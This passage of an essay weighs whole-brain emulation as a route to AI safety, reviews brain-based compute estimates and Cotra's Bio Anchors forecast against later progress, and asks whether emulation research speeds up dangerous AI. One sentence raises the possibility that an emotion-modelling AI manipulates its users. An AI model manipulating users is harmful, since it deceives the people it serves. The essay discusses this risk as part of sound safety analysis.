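In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues review several ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. Developers could train models partly on brain recordings, so that the models represent the world more as people do. Neuroscientists could try to infer what goals the brain's learning serves. Researchers could also study artificial networks with methods developed for brains. Mineault and colleagues present humans as an example of intelligence that is fairly robust and cooperative, but they acknowledge that many of their proposals are speculative and need major advances in both neuroscience and AI.

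The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is less hopeful about brain-like AI. In a series of essays that began in 2022, he divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, acquires almost all its knowledge during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger, and probably also the basis of compassion and of caring what other people think. If engineers copied only the learning system, they could build something as capable as a person but with no concern for anyone. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how human social instincts arise before somebody builds such an AI.

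This is a good reason to doubt that a brain-like design is safe in itself. How urgent the concern is depends on whether developers build such designs, and the most capable systems at present are language models. Some brain-inspired features could also introduce dangers. *NeuroAI and Beyond* mentions that an AI that models emotions and social situations well might be better at manipulating its users.

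An accurate emulation of a kind and sensible person should start out with that person's values, so nobody would have to define those values or train them into a machine. Schons first took up the subject for a similar reason, but is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

Even if an emulation arrived in time, it would have to be very accurate. Small errors in its learning rules could gradually turn it into someone else. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their measurements by training parts of the model until it worked. This training would make the emulation more capable but not necessarily more human.

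Even a perfect copy of a human brain would be in circumstances that no human has faced, because its operators could pause it, copy it or run it faster than real time. If it was meant to protect people from more powerful AI, they would probably also have to enhance it, which would change its mind far more than any drug could. A secretary's record of honesty in an office is therefore weak evidence of how a thousand enhanced copies of that secretary would behave.

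Supporters can fairly reply that developers don't fully understand or control language models either, and that people's failings are at least familiar. But developers can retrain a language model, test it millions of times and design its successor differently. The safety case for emulation is strongest if governments halt other AI development for the years it takes researchers to build an emulation. Without such a pause, other AI would probably get ahead of emulation.

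### The brain as a yardstick for forecasting AI

Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does, without proposing to copy it. They then estimate when AI developers will have that much.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, investigated the first question for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith relies mainly on a count of the signals that pass between neurons. With $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each carrying a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, the total is

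$$10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15} \text{ signals per second.}$$

Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers the neurons' own calculations and learning.

He checked the range in other ways. A network that recognises images needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to keep up with a person. If people are 100 times better at the task and use 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain for it, the whole brain comes to $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. The limit from physics is much higher: an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ standard operations a second. This limit applies to the brain only if the brain computes in a similar way.

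Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer.

The detailed emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, about 14,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from how often the program updates each synapse:

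$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Emulation:}\quad & 1.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times 10{,}000 \text{ updates/s} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \\
\text{Carlsmith:}\quad & 1.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times 1 \text{ spike/s} \times 6 \approx 10^{15}
\end{aligned}$$

The six operations per spike are an illustrative value within Carlsmith's range. An emulation that updates synapses only when spikes arrive needs about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. This is still 300 times Carlsmith's central figure, which includes only enough detail to do the brain's tasks. An emulation needs more because it has to do those tasks in the same way as the brain, so it models each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail.

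Computers passed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s long ago. The supercomputer Fugaku could perform about $4 \times 10^{17}$ in 2020, and a single H100 comes close to $10^{15}$ when it multiplies large tables of numbers. Neither machine by itself produced human-level AI. Carlsmith had warned of this, because somebody still has to create the software, and training a system takes far more computing than running it.

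### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for that training in a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors". She used several biological reference points, or anchors, to estimate the computing needed to train "transformative AI". Such AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making the economy grow about ten times as fast.

The simplest anchor is a human upbringing. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first 32 years. Other anchors are estimates of how much training a network about as large as the brain would need, depending on whether it learns from tasks that take seconds or years. The highest adds up the computing done by all animals' nervous systems during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90 percent of the probability among the anchors and kept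 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

If training needs $R$ operations, developers could afford $E_0$ in 2020, and the effective amount grows by a factor $g$ each year, then AI arrives in the year

$$t = 2020 + \frac{\log(R/E_0)}{\log g}.$$

"Effective" means the figure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, called the method the best available in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

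In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing operations is no better, because a brain and an AI use operations so differently.

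He could point to earlier failures, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. The computers Moravec expected arrived in 2008, close to schedule, but human-level AI did not. Karnofsky replied that biological anchors are meant to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

### How the forecasts have done

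In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she had expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 percent. She had based her estimate largely on one study of image recognition, then lowered it, and had said this was the part she had researched least. Overall, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

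In a simplified calculation, the assumed growth rate shifts the date by about a decade. Suppose training needs a trillion times the effective computing of 2020. Developers reach that level in about 2042 if effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2032 if it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting only the growth rate for algorithms gives 2033. When the blogger John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues caution that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model, and that modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can move the date by decades.

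Alexander thinks Cotra's approach mostly held up, because progress has been smooth and measurable, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the paradigm did change, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. It also criticizes the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the computation, as a sign that the method was unrealistic. Alexander answers that removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

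Cotra's forecast was wrong about how fast people learn to build AI, one of the two factors Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. But researchers measured that rate a few years later, and the corrected model gives a date that many forecasters now find reasonable. Yudkowsky was closer on timing because he expected AI well before 2050, but he gave few numbers to test. The simplest anchor does not provide enough computation for AGI. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, as many as in 20 human upbringings, and the result was not AGI.

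Cotra's 2052 forecast was for AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as before, and no one has disproved it. Growth is nowhere near that fast now, and even very capable AI might take years to have that effect.

Some leading forecasters have since stopped using the brain as a benchmark. The AI Futures Project bases its model on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines shortened slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

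### Could emulation research do harm?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity oppose research on emulation, although they would welcome a finished one. They argue as follows:

1. Long before anyone emulates a whole brain, researchers will have accurate models of parts of it, such as how a neuron learns over several days.
2. Some of those models will contain the methods that make brains intelligent.
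3. AI companies have the staff and the computers to put such methods to use quickly.
4. A more powerful AI needs only a few of these methods, but an emulation with human values needs nearly everything that makes a person humane.
5. So the research will speed up dangerous AI for years, and will make up for this only if it succeeds completely.

Secrecy might prevent the harm, but a project this large would need thousands of people, so its methods would be hard to keep private. Researchers could also try to copy the brain without understanding it, but the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a useful piece of one. They could leave out long-term learning, but a model that can't learn would have little advantage over a language model.

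An opposing estimate puts the effect at about a day for every $100 million. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress and that the world spends around $1.4 billion a year on the relevant kind:

$$0.03 \times \frac{\$100 \text{ million}}{\$1.4 \text{ billion}} \times 365 \text{ days} \approx 0.8 \text{ days}.$$

With more cautious or more generous assumptions, the answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

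The 3 percent is the weak point, because it is a guess based partly on past borrowings. Opponents of the research expect the future to differ from the past, because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much that AI companies would want. If there is instead a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years, neuroscience accounts for 10 percent of progress, and spending $100 million advances AI by 2.6 days. If emulation research is also ten times as likely as other neuroscience to make the discovery, the figure rises to 26 days.

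An expected speed-up of 0.8 days could also mean a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of bringing dangerous AI forward by five years. Schons's plan for a human emulation costs tens of billions of dollars. At the original rate, $30 billion would speed AI up by about eight months, although most of that spending would come in the 2030s and 2040s, when AGI may already exist.

The case for harm also has problems. Researchers have released a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain and one of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and there is no sign that either has improved a leading AI model. This is consistent with the argument, since little effect is expected until the science is much further along, but that also makes the argument hard to test. A discovery about the brain would also have to improve on what AI developers were finding by other means, and they are finding a lot. But at least some investors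 expect neuroscience to pay off, since the company Flourish has a reported $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm".

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the brain holds something valuable that AI developers won't soon discover on their own. Anyone who thinks it does and hopes to use it to build better AI should also take the risk seriously. People who think it doesn't have little reason to fear emulation research or to expect better AI from it.

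The risk varies by project. The brain's rules of plasticity, or learning rules, are the part most likely to help AI, since AI is still weak at learning continually and from little data. A wiring diagram would help AI less. Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping connectomes looks good for safety, partly because it could help explain human social instincts. Funders could therefore support mapping and be more careful with research on learning rules, but that approach wouldn't produce a full emulation.

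The safety benefit of funding emulation now also looks small. $100 million would bring forward an emulation developed after AGI by only about a week, according to the calculation that gives a day of harm. If those numbers are right, the case for funding the research rests mostly on its potential benefits to science and medicine.
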